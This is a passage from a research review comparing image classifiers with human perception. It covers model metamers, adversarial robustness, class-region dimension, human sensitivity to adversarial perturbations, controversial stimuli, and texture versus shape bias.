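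Feather and colleagues first tested five ordinary ImageNet networks, then five trained on larger datasets. Metamers from early layers looked much like the original photographs, and people recognised them. People recognised fewer metamers from later layers, and their accuracy was close to chance at the last layers of all ten networks, although the networks still classified the metamers as accurately as the photographs. Many late-layer metamers looked like noise. People's answers to them followed no consistent pattern, so the images apparently contained no faint trace of the object that different people could pick up.

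Two networks trained to recognise spoken words gave a similar result. People chose each word from 793 options, and their accuracy dropped sharply for metamers from the networks' late layers. *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (2019), an earlier paper from the same group, introduced the test for both images and speech.

An unsuccessful search doesn't explain the poor recognition, because the metamers' activations usually had a correlation close to 1 with those of the photograph, and metamers with a closer match were no easier to recognise. But the starting image does affect which metamers the search finds. The cat photograph is one of its own metamers, and a search that started near it would find other recognisable ones. Starting from noise shows that the set of metamers also contains unrecognisable images, but not what share of the set they make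 up.

### Which kinds of training help

Training with labels could be the cause, because a network that only has to output "cat" can discard everything else about the picture. To test this, Feather and colleagues made metamers for four networks trained without labels. These networks learned to give similar outputs to different versions of a picture, such as two crops of it, so their training rewarded invariance directly. Some had more recognisable metamers at intermediate layers, but recognition again approached chance at the end of the network.

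Reliance on texture doesn't explain the result either. Training on stylised ImageNet pictures makes a network rely more on shape, but the metamers of two networks trained this way were just as hard to recognise as those of networks trained on ordinary photographs.

All five adversarially trained networks had more recognisable metamers than ordinary networks of the same design, while training with random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect. Late-layer metamers were still harder to recognise than photographs. The scores may also overstate how recognisable the metamers are, because people can sometimes pick the right icon out of 16 from a badly distorted image.

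Ilyas and colleagues' robustified images had already shown a similar difference between robust and ordinary networks. In 2019, Engstrom and colleagues had argued from inverted representations that robust training makes networks more human-like. Feather and colleagues added to this work by measuring how well people recognise such images.

Feather and colleagues tested whether smoothing alone could make an ordinary AlexNet's metamers as recognisable as those of robust networks, which look smoother. When they added a penalty for rough images to the search for metamers, people recognised the results more often, but not as often as metamers from an adversarially trained network.

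The degree of robustness mattered little. Across 26 image networks, robustness correlated at 0.73 with the recognisability of final-layer metamers, but most of this correlation came from the gap between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant, though a sample this small could miss a weak relationship.

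Two modified versions of AlexNet separate adversarial robustness from the recognisability of metamers more clearly. One blurs its internal maps before reducing their resolution, which stops fine detail from turning into false coarse patterns. The other begins with fixed filters modelled on the primary visual cortex and was trained with added noise. The two networks were about equally robust to adversarial perturbations, but people recognised the blurring network's metamers much more often, especially at intermediate layers. Something other than a network's robust accuracy must therefore affect its invariances.

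Feather and colleagues also suggest that people may not discard information the way these networks do. A visual system could represent an object's identity and its pose separately, which would let it recognize a cat from any angle while still retaining information about the angle. Training on several tasks at once might push a network towards such a representation, but they did not test this.

### Other networks as judges

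Feather and colleagues found that networks trained on the same photographs mostly did not recognise each other's metamers, which suggests that neither the task nor the data determines what a network ignores. Other networks rarely recognised metamers from the late layers of an ordinary ResNet-50, and they recognised those from networks trained without labels no more often. Across 219 layers of many networks, the metamers that other networks recognised were largely the ones that people recognised. Feather and colleagues conclude that much of what a network ignores is peculiar to that network, and that adversarial training removes some of these peculiarities.

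People might have peculiar invariances of their own, but nobody can check this without reading out and matching brain activity. Feather and colleagues consider this possibility a weak defence of the networks, because changes in training and architecture reduced the networks' peculiar invariances, which are therefore not inevitable.

Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, repeated the test with 12 image categories, using 12 networks to classify the images. They made metamers at a late convolutional layer of an ordinary ResNet-50. Ordinary networks recognised 31.0% of these and robust networks 12.1%, while guessing would give 8.3%. When they used a robust ResNet-50 to make the metamers instead, ordinary networks recognised 99.4% and robust networks 99.0%.

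The contrast may be exaggerated, because the search appears to have worked poorly on the ordinary network. At the late layer, the ordinary network's metamers were an average distance of 357 from the photographs they should have matched, almost as far as another photograph of the same category (385). In the robust network, the corresponding distances were 8 and 239. Some of the ordinary network's images were therefore probably not metamers, and a poor match alone could make them hard to recognise.

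If the peculiarities are specific to individual networks, an image that matches a photograph in several networks at once should be easier to recognise. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tested this by switching networks every ten steps of the search. One group had four convolutional networks, including AlexNet and ResNet-50. Other groups had vision transformers, or robust versions of either type.

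Both the ordinary and the robust convolutional groups produced metamers that other networks could recognise even when the matched layers were 80% of the way through each network, but ordinary transformers did not. Robust transformers produced metamers that looked natural but that other networks often misclassified. Lukas and colleagues judged the metamers with about 25 other networks and nine measures of image quality, but not with human participants.

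Part of the improvement in recognition comes from the number of networks alone. Each added network is another condition that the image has to meet, so fewer images qualify, and with enough conditions only close copies of the photograph would remain. Better recognition is therefore not evidence that the networks share human invariances. The difference between convolutional networks and transformers is more informative, because both groups had four members.

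### Distant images with the same response

A metamer has to reproduce every activation in a layer, but a classifier's answer depends on far fewer numbers. Tausani and colleagues searched for images that differ as much as possible from a reference image but produce about the same response in one output, such as the one for "cup". They measured the difference in the pixels, in a middle layer or in a late layer.

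Their search uses a separate network, the generator, to turn a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture. In each of up to 500 rounds, the program makes 50 pictures and ranks them by how far they are from the reference and how little the "cup" response has changed. It then creates new lists similar to those that produced the best pictures. Since the method needs only the responses and not gradients, it could in principle work on neurons in an animal's brain.

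For a robust ResNet-50, the search found images at an average pixel-space distance of 282 from the reference photographs, about twice the distance between two photographs of the same category. Increasing the distance in pixel space mainly changed brightness and contrast. Increasing it in a middle layer changed texture and colour, and increasing it in a late layer changed the viewpoint or the number of objects.

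The response is only approximately unchanged. In one experiment, the response to the distant images was on average 34% lower than the response to the reference, an image synthesised to excite an output as strongly as possible. Most of these responses were still as high as the top 0.1% of responses to natural photographs. The search also ignores the other outputs, so a high response for "cup" doesn't guarantee that the network's final answer is "cup".

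Twenty-five people then classified the images after seeing each one for 50 milliseconds. They recognised images from the robust network more often than those from the ordinary one, in line with the results for metamers. But the two networks showed opposite trends with depth. For the robust network, people did best when the search had increased the difference in pixels and worst when it had increased the difference in a late layer's activations. For the ordinary network, they did best with the late layer.

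Other networks showed a broadly similar pattern:

| Network searched | Judges | Pixels pushed apart | Middle layer pushed apart | Late layer pushed apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary networks | 39.7% | 47.6% | 77.9% |
| Ordinary | Robust networks | 22.4% | 25.6% | 63.6% |
| Robust | Ordinary networks | 84.3% | 72.2% | 72.1% |
| Robust | Robust networks | 93.6% | 85.7% | 88.8% |

When the late layer was pushed apart, ordinary judges recognised the ordinary network's images slightly more often than the robust network's. Robust networks therefore seem most similar to people in the brightness and contrast changes they ignore, and their advantage shrinks for more abstract changes.

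The decline may be specific to one kind of adversarial training. The robust network in these tests was trained against perturbations of limited Euclidean length. When Tausani and colleagues searched a network trained against maximum-norm perturbations, similarly trained judges recognised its images equally well or better at greater depth. The researchers did not show these images to people.

The generator also affects the results, because it learned from natural pictures and the program can only find images that the generator can draw. The ordinary network's images lacked the fine noise that usually appears when a search can change pixels freely, which probably made them easier to recognise. Feather and colleagues saw a similar gain when they penalised rough images. A recognisable result therefore doesn't show that the ordinary network would reject noise.

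### The dimension of a class region

Salvatore and colleagues studied the size of the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class, which they call a perceptual manifold. For CIFAR-10, they count an image as confidently assigned if the network gives the class a probability above 0.9. To sample from the "cat" manifold, a program starts with random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the probability of "cat", stopping once it passes 0.9.

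From a million samples, they estimated the region's dimension in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λⱼ of the samples along their main directions of variation:

$$d_{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, the result is 3. If their variance is 100 in one direction and 1 in each of 100 others, the result is only about 4. The measure counts directions with a large share of the variance, so a low value doesn't mean the samples never vary in other directions.

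The other estimate compares each sample's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the second nearest. In d dimensions, the second neighbour is more than μ times as far away as the first for a fraction μ⁻ᵈ of samples. In 20 dimensions, it is at least 1% further away for 82% of samples, but in 500 dimensions for only 0.7%. A reliable estimate would need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension, so for large regions the method gives only a lower bound.

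For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and the neighbour method gave at least 500. Natural images of a single class gave about 10 and 20 respectively. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks and people are "exponentially misaligned", since volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. On ImageNet, a standard ResNet-50 had a participation ratio of over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images.

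The caption-matching model CLIP gave similar results. For "a photo of a bedroom" and similar captions, the participation ratio was above 135,000, compared with about 20 for real photographs of such scenes. A caption of random letters gave practically the same value as the real captions, so the ratio carries no information about the concept in the caption. The samples all looked like noise.

Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional class regions. For the most robust, the dimension was about 250 by participation ratio and about 150 by a neighbour-based estimate. Even in these networks, the regions' main directions of variation overlapped with those of photographs only slightly more than random directions would.

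A few samples from robust networks looked like real objects. People could recognise deer, dogs and horses in samples from a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, and the regions for these classes had participation ratios of 80, 133 and 140, respectively. A network with 43.21% robust accuracy produced only unrecognisable samples, and its participation ratios ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. A network can therefore be considerably robust even when nearly all the samples from its frog region look like noise.

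### From dimension to vulnerability

Salvatore and colleagues argue that adversarial examples arise because class regions have high dimension. A region that extends in almost every direction fills much of the space of possible images, so any picture of a dog must lie close to the "cat" region. They support this with an idealised model in which the class region is an ellipsoid. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 when the ellipsoid has few dimensions to about 50 when it has all 3,072.

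But a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image a distance of only 1.7. Even the full-dimensional ellipsoid is therefore about four times farther away than the usual attack can reach. High dimension brings the region closer in this model, but not close enough to explain adversarial examples.

Nakkiran's black and white images are a clearer counterexample. A classifier that uses only average brightness is very robust on them. It divides the space of possible images in half, so its "white" region has the highest possible dimension, yet that region is far from the black images.

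The measurements on real networks have a different problem because the samples began as noise. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, slightly below 3,072 because of chance correlations. The ordinary network's samples have almost the same ratio, 3,060. Small changes were enough to move them into the class region, so they kept the spread of the original noise.

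If the search had started from photographs of dogs and ships instead of noise, small changes would again have been enough to make the ordinary network output "cat", and the samples would have varied in much the same way as the photographs. Their participation ratio would probably have been close to that of natural images, even though the network and its class region were the same. Salvatore and colleagues did start from natural images in one check, for the "truck" class. The distance to the region was slightly smaller than the distance from noise and strongly correlated with it. This supports using noise to compare distances, but it doesn't show that the dimension would stay the same.

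The comparison with people is also uneven, because photographs are only a small part of what people would call a cat. People would still see a cat if any of the image's 3,072 pixel values changed slightly, so the human "cat" region extends in every direction too. A fair comparison would apply the same search to people's judgments, or measure the network's region using only photographs. The experiment does show that ordinary networks confidently label a vast range of noise images that people would not.

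Comparisons between networks avoid some of these problems because all the searches started from noise. They are still biased towards finding a link between dimension and robustness, since a robust network requires larger changes, which reduce the original spread of the noise. Salvatore and colleagues also sometimes had to add momentum or extra noise to the search, mostly for the more robust networks. The threshold of 0.9 is also stricter for those networks. They typically give only 60% to 70% probability to test images that they classify correctly, so many images of real cats would fall outside a robust network's "cat" region.

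Salvatore and colleagues see the shrinking regions as evidence against explaining adversarial examples by non-robust features alone, because robust networks do more than ignore certain features. But the two accounts may be compatible. If a network stops responding to faint patterns, a noise image needs larger and more visible changes before the network classifies it as a cat, which would lower the measured dimension. None of the 18 networks had been trained specifically to have small class regions. Training a network that way, without adversarial examples, would test whether lowering the dimension makes it more robust.

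## How human judgments compare with those of robust models

Nobody can compute the gradient of a person's visual system, so researchers use networks to make perturbations and then show people the perturbed images. If a perturbation shifts people's answers in the same direction as a network's, it must contain something that both respond to.

### Small perturbations and human choices

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, designed perturbations to fool ten ImageNet networks at once, because an attack that fools several networks is more likely to fool another. They also gave the networks an extra first layer that blurs the outer parts of the image, much as the eye does. Their maximum-norm limit was 32/255, which is eight times the usual ImageNet limit and large enough for people to notice.

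Thirty-eight people saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten flashes of noise, and chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned the perturbation upside down before adding it to the image, which preserves its size and general texture but hardly affects networks. On two networks not used to create the perturbations, upright perturbations succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, while inverted ones changed fewer than 1.5% of predictions.

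People made more errors with the upright perturbations. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with the same design and numbers of participants, and probably the same data. It reports an average increase in errors of 4 to 9 percentage points, or 0.66 standard deviations.

To test whether perturbations cause extra errors only by making objects harder to see, Elsayed and colleagues also showed people images that fitted neither label, such as an airplane perturbed towards "dog" by 40/255, and had them choose between "cat" and "dog". People chose the label the perturbation targeted more than half the time, so the perturbation had made the images look more like that class. The bias was significant only when people answered quickly.

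Elsayed and colleagues' images generally did not fool people who had unlimited time to view them. When Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit for images of cats and dogs, people's error rate was 13.5% with the upright perturbation and 8.9% with the control. They suggest that such a large perturbation may simply cover parts of the picture that people need.

Their main experiments used much smaller budgets, from 2/255 to 16/255, and no time limit. In one of them, people saw two copies of the same picture, for example an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks they chose the copy that looked more like a cat, and in others the one that looked more like a truck. Both copies show the same omelette, so the visible object cannot decide the answer. Nearly 400 people took part in each of three such experiments:

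| Pair of images | Choices above the 50% expected by chance (95% interval) | Correlation with the bias of an unattacked network |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed towards and away from the object's own class | 3 to 5 points | 0.13 |
| Perturbed towards another class, and the same perturbation mirrored | 5 to 7 points | 0.29 |
| Perturbed towards two different classes | 5 to 7 points | 0.18 |

Each design has a weakness. An image might look more like its own class because the perturbation sharpened it, and a mirrored perturbation may be less visible than the original. The last design avoids both problems, since people chose differently between the same two images when the question changed, but asking which omelette looks more like a cat is odd.

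### Why a bias is not the same as being fooled

At a perturbation size of 2/255, people chose the matching omelette 52% of the time, while a network not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. If the perturbation determines the answer in a share s of trials and the rest are random guesses between two options, the probability of the matching choice is s + (1 − s)/2. This gives an s of 4% for people and about 71% for the network.

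Even the 4% comes from a task in which the visible object favours neither answer. To fool someone in ordinary classification, the perturbation would have to influence their answer more than the visible object does. Perturbations do this in networks, but people made few errors when they classified single images with perturbations of 16/255. The effect at 2/255 was about 0.2 of the standard deviation between participants. An effect of this size is detectable in a large group but is little help in predicting what any one person will choose.

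These experiments show that the perturbations are at least slightly visible to people, but not that people respond to non-robust features. Goh's work on relabelled images showed that an attack can also move robust features slightly towards the target class. Slightly more cat-like edges could be enough to determine which of two omelette images a person chooses. In another experiment, people preferred images perturbed with a transformer to images perturbed with a convolutional network. The transformer's perturbations contained more edges, and this difference correlated weakly (0.16) with people's choices.

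Researchers also disagree about whether people can guess a network's wrong answer. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) reports an experiment in which 87% of participants identified the network's label more often than chance, on images where the perturbation changed as few as 2% of the pixels, near the border. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of this agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by a short list of possible answers. Agreement fell to near chance in experiments that controlled for the choice of images and answers. People may also guess a network's label without seeing the object it names.

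### Perturbations made with robust networks

Robust networks produce perturbations that affect people far more strongly. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) perturbed ImageNet photographs by a Euclidean length of up to 30, which would change each colour value by about 20 steps if spread evenly. Random noise of that length does not stop people from recognising the object, and two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine animal categories.

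When Gaziv and colleagues used an ordinary ResNet-50 to guide the perturbation, people nearly always reported the original animal. When they used a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at a Euclidean budget of 3, about 90% of reports no longer named that animal. When they also chose the new category in advance, people reported it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. Blending in a real photograph of the target category within the same budget had almost no effect.

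Elsayed and colleagues needed very short exposures, but in this study, varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference. The perturbations also worked on photographs from the internet, with a success rate of 55%.

These results are relevant to Tramèr and colleagues' argument that a perturbation budget can be large enough to allow changes to the object itself. For many photographs, the smallest change that alters people's answer has a length below 30, which is less than a quarter of the typical distance to another photograph.

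The same problem affects the standard CIFAR-10 test. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked a network with 74% robust accuracy at 8/255 and showed people images that had fooled it. They estimate that about 10% of attacked test images no longer fit their original label, so a classifier that always agreed with people would have a robust accuracy of about 90%. Over a third of their network's errors could be on such images. The human study was small, so these shares are rough, but they suggest that attacks at 8/255 change the visible object more often than Addepalli and colleagues judged from example images, at least when the attacked network is robust.

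### Images on which two networks disagree

Gaziv and colleagues changed images along directions that a robust network is sensitive to and found that people are sensitive to them too. This doesn't establish that the network and people change their answers at the same point. Ordinary test photographs are little help in locating those points, because accurate networks mostly classify such photographs the same way.

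Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, instead searched for images that two networks classify differently. For networks A and B and classes a and b, a program started from noise and raised the score

$$\min\{\,p_A(a),\;1-p_A(b),\;p_B(b),\;1-p_B(a)\,\}$$

where p_A(a) is the probability that A assigns to class a. The score is high only if A detects a cat and no horse, say, while B detects a horse and no cat. A person who sees just one of the two animals contradicts one of the networks, and a person who sees neither contradicts both.

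Images made for pairs of ordinary CIFAR-10 networks didn't look like anything in particular, while those made with adversarially trained networks more often contained a recognisable object. Sixty people rated how likely each image was to contain each class. Adversarially trained networks predicted these ratings better than ordinary ones, and only a hybrid network that also learned to model the images themselves did better. The average of the other participants' ratings predicted a participant's ratings better than any network did. On unaltered photographs alone, the best predictor was an ordinary network pretrained on ImageNet.

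Reznik and colleagues applied the idea to their four robust ImageNet networks. Earlier searches against pairs of robust networks had often produced unrecognisable images, which reveal little about the boundary between two kinds of object. They therefore searched only among images that a generator, BigGAN, can draw, much as Tausani and colleagues did. The program adjusted 128 numbers that control the picture's appearance and two that control the mixture of classes A and B, to minimise

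$$-\log p_1(A\mid x)-\log p_2(B\mid x)$$

This is small when one network confidently outputs A and the other confidently outputs B. Each run of the search drew 22 pictures per round for up to 500 rounds.

The set has 1,008 images, three for each combination of six pairs of networks and 56 ordered pairs of classes. Sixty people each judged 168 images without a time limit, so every image received ten judgments. For each one, they chose between the two networks' labels and reported whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

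| Compared with a participant's choice | Images | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four networks | Made to set it against another network | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| Majority of the other participants | The same images | 85.0% to 86.8% |
| Each of the four networks | Made with two of the other networks | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 further robust networks | All | 67.3% on average |
| Another participant | All | 81.3% on average |

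### What the agreement figures measure

The four figures near 50% had to average 50% because the two networks give opposite answers for every image, so each human choice agrees with exactly one of them. But the construction did not force all four networks to score about the same. If one had matched people 86% of the time and the other three had scored the same as each other, those three would have scored about 38%. Reznik and colleagues also simulated participants whose choices followed one network's probabilities, and that network scored 85.5% to 87.9%.

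None of the four networks was clearly closer to people than the others. This was also true for images that all ten participants labelled the same way, where agreement ranged from 45.3% to 54.5%, and for answers that participants were certain about. When Reznik and colleagues took confidence into account, the two convolutional networks showed a weak positive correspondence with people.

The search selected images on which two networks strongly disagreed, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that robust networks disagree with people about half of all images. One run could try 11,000 pictures to find a single strong disagreement, and the experiment kept only the best results of several runs. Two networks could agree on nearly every photograph and the search could still find such images. The same four networks choose the correct one of 1,000 labels for 71.0% to 79.7% of ordinary ImageNet photographs.

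The 17 further networks provide a fairer test because the search did not target them and so could not exploit their individual flaws. The mismatch was much smaller for these networks, but their agreement with participants was still 14 percentage points lower than participants' agreement with one another (95% interval 11.9 to 16.0). This figure does not estimate the gap for ordinary photographs, because every image comes from a region where robust networks disagree.

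People may also disagree more about such images than about photographs. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) proposes that people differ in how they perceive images on a network's class boundaries. If so, people usually agree more than 81.3% of the time.

Pairs of the 17 networks agreed 67.2% of the time, no more often than the networks agreed with people. If adversarial training had given them all the same non-human decision boundary, they should have agreed with each other more. Their errors therefore seem largely specific to each network, like the model-specific invariances that Feather and colleagues found with metamers. If so, a majority vote of the 17 should match people better than a typical single network does, which researchers could check with the published model outputs.

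Among the 17 networks, neither robust accuracy nor standard accuracy was significantly correlated with human agreement. This sample is too small to rule out a moderate relationship, but the results give no reason to expect that networks ranked higher on RobustBench have boundaries closer to people's.

### Shared sensitivities and different boundaries

These results are compatible with evidence that robust networks are closer to people on other measures. Feather and colleagues, Gaziv and colleagues, and Golan and colleagues compared robust networks with ordinary ones. Reznik and colleagues compared only robust networks with people, so their experiment doesn't show whether adversarial training moved the networks' boundaries closer to people's or further away.

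A network and a person can also respond to the same change but switch labels at different points. Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations typically had to be about twice as strong to change people's answers as often as a robust network's. Between dog and cat, there will therefore be many images that people still call dogs but the network does not. A large enough perturbation changes both answers, so a test that uses only large perturbations would show that people and the network are sensitive to the same change but would miss the difference in where they switch.

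Reznik and colleagues also point out that their generated images could lie outside the perturbation budget around any photograph, and adversarial training doesn't directly determine where a decision boundary should run in that region.

The type of training may also matter. All of Reznik and colleagues' networks were trained to resist maximum-norm perturbations. Gaziv and colleagues mostly used networks trained on Euclidean perturbations, and found that networks trained with the maximum norm had a much weaker effect on people. Testing Euclidean-trained networks on the 1,008 images would show how much of the mismatch depends on the choice of norm.

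People and classifiers can also draw category boundaries differently on images that nobody optimised against a network. In *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to blend "a duck" and "a rabbit" in varying proportions. They estimated the proportion at which "rabbit" became the more common answer for people and for eight pretrained ImageNet classifiers. The classifiers generally switched to "rabbit" earlier than people did, though the difference was smaller for blends of elephants and rabbits. They did not study adversarial training, and they leave open whether the difference comes from how the classifiers were trained or from peculiarities of the generated images.

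Training a network to model images as well as labels might constrain its boundaries farther from the photographs. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, tested this kind of training with networks that differ only in the balance between two goals:

$$\log p(x,y)=\log p(y\mid x)+\log p(x)$$

Networks can be trained to label images correctly, by maximizing log p(y | x), and to assign high probability to real images, by maximizing log p(x). In six comparisons with people, which included judgments of similarity, judgments of gloss, and uncertainty about ambiguous pictures, the most human-like networks always combined both goals, often in roughly equal parts. This fits the success of Golan and colleagues' hybrid network on CIFAR-10. However, none of the six comparisons used images made to expose disagreement, and Reznik and colleagues consider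 it untested whether combining the goals would bring networks' boundaries closer to people's on ImageNet.

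## What networks use in unaltered photographs

Most images given to a classifier have not been deliberately perturbed. An ordinary photograph of a cat has an outline, fur, colours and probably some faint patterns that also predict the label. These cues normally agree, so a correct answer doesn't show which ones the network used.

### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, created images whose shape and texture came from different classes. They used style transfer, which changes the fine patterns of one picture to match those of another but keeps its main contours. Their best-known example is a photograph of a cat altered to have the skin of an elephant. An ordinary ResNet-50 gave the original photograph a 71.1% probability of being a tabby cat and the altered one a 63.9% probability of being an Indian elephant.

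The full test had 1,280 such images, made from 160 pictures of objects and 48 pictures of textures in 16 everyday categories. Ten people saw each image briefly and then clicked one of 16 icons. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. People told to ignore the shape and name the texture still showed a substantial preference for shape.

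The preference for texture came largely from the training data. Geirhos and colleagues gave every ImageNet picture the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures matched the shape 81% of the time. They also tested a network that can only combine evidence from separate patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Its top five guesses included the correct label for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, but for only 10.0% of the stylised ones when it was trained on those. ImageNet thus contains enough local information for a network to do fairly well without learning objects' overall shapes.

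A classifier can prefer texture without relying on non-robust features. The texture of elephant skin, for example, is plainly visible, and a small perturbation does not necessarily erase it.

### Problems with the conflict test

These figures from 2018 became the standard evidence that convolutional networks classify by texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues dispute that reading in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). They point out that the texture pictures also contained colours and pieces of outline, and that style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object. People clicked on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

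*Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) describes an experiment that replaced the background of test images with white and then gradually restored it. A ResNet-50's preference for texture rose in proportion to the amount of background restored. It also rose with the size of the object, perhaps because doubling an object's width doubles the length of its outline but quadruples the area its texture covers.

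Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object that the score ignores how often a network recognises either the shape or the texture. A network that recognises the shape in 8% of the images and the texture in 2% scores the same as one that recognises them in 80% and 20%. This matters because recognition was poor when Kim and colleagues let ImageNet networks choose from all their labels. The networks identified the shape in only 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. People also agreed with each other much less about the textures than about the shapes.

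### Preference and reliance

Burgert and colleagues argue that the conflict test measures preference, meaning which cue determines the label when two cues conflict. Preference can differ from reliance, which is how much accuracy a network loses when a cue is missing. Suppose a network adds up evidence for each label, and a cat's outline contributes 3 points to "cat" while its fur contributes 4. If elephant skin replaces the fur and adds 4 points to "elephant", then "elephant" wins by 4 to 3, and the test records a preference for texture. If the fur is smoothed away instead, "cat" wins by 3 to 0, so the network still classifies the image correctly without the texture.

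To measure reliance, Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time in 800 photographs from 16 categories. They cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the blocks to disrupt its overall shape, or used a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. A filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges weakened the texture, and conversion to greyscale removed the colour. Twenty people saw the same pictures for 200 milliseconds and chose from written category names instead of icons. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained:

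| Observer | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXt V2, a newer convolutional network | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that modern training greatly reduces this reliance. But their shuffling removed more information than their smoothing did. By their measurements, a 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape information, while a smoothing filter nearly identical to the one in their experiment left about 52% of the texture. This difference could partly explain why shuffling reduced performance more.

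The shuffled pictures are better evidence against the texture account. Each block was about 37 pixels wide and kept its texture, yet the basic ResNet-50 retained only 27.6% of its accuracy. If this network needed only texture, it should have done much better.

Shuffling also creates a grid of false edges. As a control, Burgert and colleagues drew the edges from an 8 by 8 shuffle onto intact pictures. The basic ResNet-50 scored 54.0% on these and 6.9% on fully shuffled pictures, so the lines alone could explain about half of the loss. ConvNeXt V2 scored 91.1% and 34.7%, respectively. Some of the apparent difference in how much the models rely on local shape may therefore come from how well they tolerate grid lines, although the lines also interrupt some real contours.

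Most of the 800 photographs were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, so they probably contained several clear cues, and losing one would do less harm. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, networks kept an average of 62% of their accuracy when the texture was smoothed and 24% after a 6 by 6 shuffle. Texture is therefore more important for ordinary ImageNet classification than the table suggests, but local shape still seems to matter more. The balance also depends on the subject of the images. Networks trained on satellite and aerial pictures lost much more accuracy when the texture was smoothed, and those trained on most of the medical datasets lost much more without colour.

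Kim and colleagues instead used 6,000 images that each present only one cue. Ten classes, such as hourglasses, are recognisable by shape, and ten others, such as brain coral, by texture. An image scores 1 if the network ranks the correct label first, 1/2 if second, and so on. An ordinary ResNet-50's texture score made up 0.49 of its combined shape and texture score, so it had almost no preference. Its texture preference on the older conflict images was 0.77.

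The 0.49 depends partly on which classes Kim and colleagues chose, because an easier set of textures would raise it. They also found no significant change in preference after adversarial training, whereas the conflict test shows a strong shift towards shape. They count this in favour of their test because they expected adversarial training to have no such effect. That expectation may be wrong, since Feather and colleagues found that adversarial training makes a network's metamers easier for people to recognise.

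### What coarse and fine detail contribute

Filtering images by spatial frequency, as in the experiments on margins, avoids having to decide what counts as shape or texture. Training and testing a network on filtered images shows how much label information they contain. Training it on ordinary images and filtering only the test images shows how much it depends on what the filter removed, though the network may also fail because the filtered images differ from those it was trained on.

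Both the low and high spatial frequencies of an image contain a lot of information. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered images. Accuracy exceeded 30% on low-pass images that looked like simple blobs of colour, and reached about 50% on high-pass images whose content was nearly invisible until the researchers amplified the contrast.

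Networks trained on ordinary images depend far more on coarse information than on fine detail. *On the Performance of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports an accuracy of 71.41% on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Mild low-pass filtering of the test images lowered this to between 59% and 66%, whereas high-pass filtering lowered it to between 2% and 6%. A network trained on fine detail alone can reach 50% accuracy, but one trained on complete images can classify very few images from that detail.

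CIFAR-10 is different, as the earlier results from networks trained on filtered images suggested. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023), severe low-pass filtering reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 18.6%. Another network, trained to respond mainly to low frequencies, still reached 78.3% on the same images. The ordinary network had therefore learned to depend on fine detail, even though most of the images can be classified without it.

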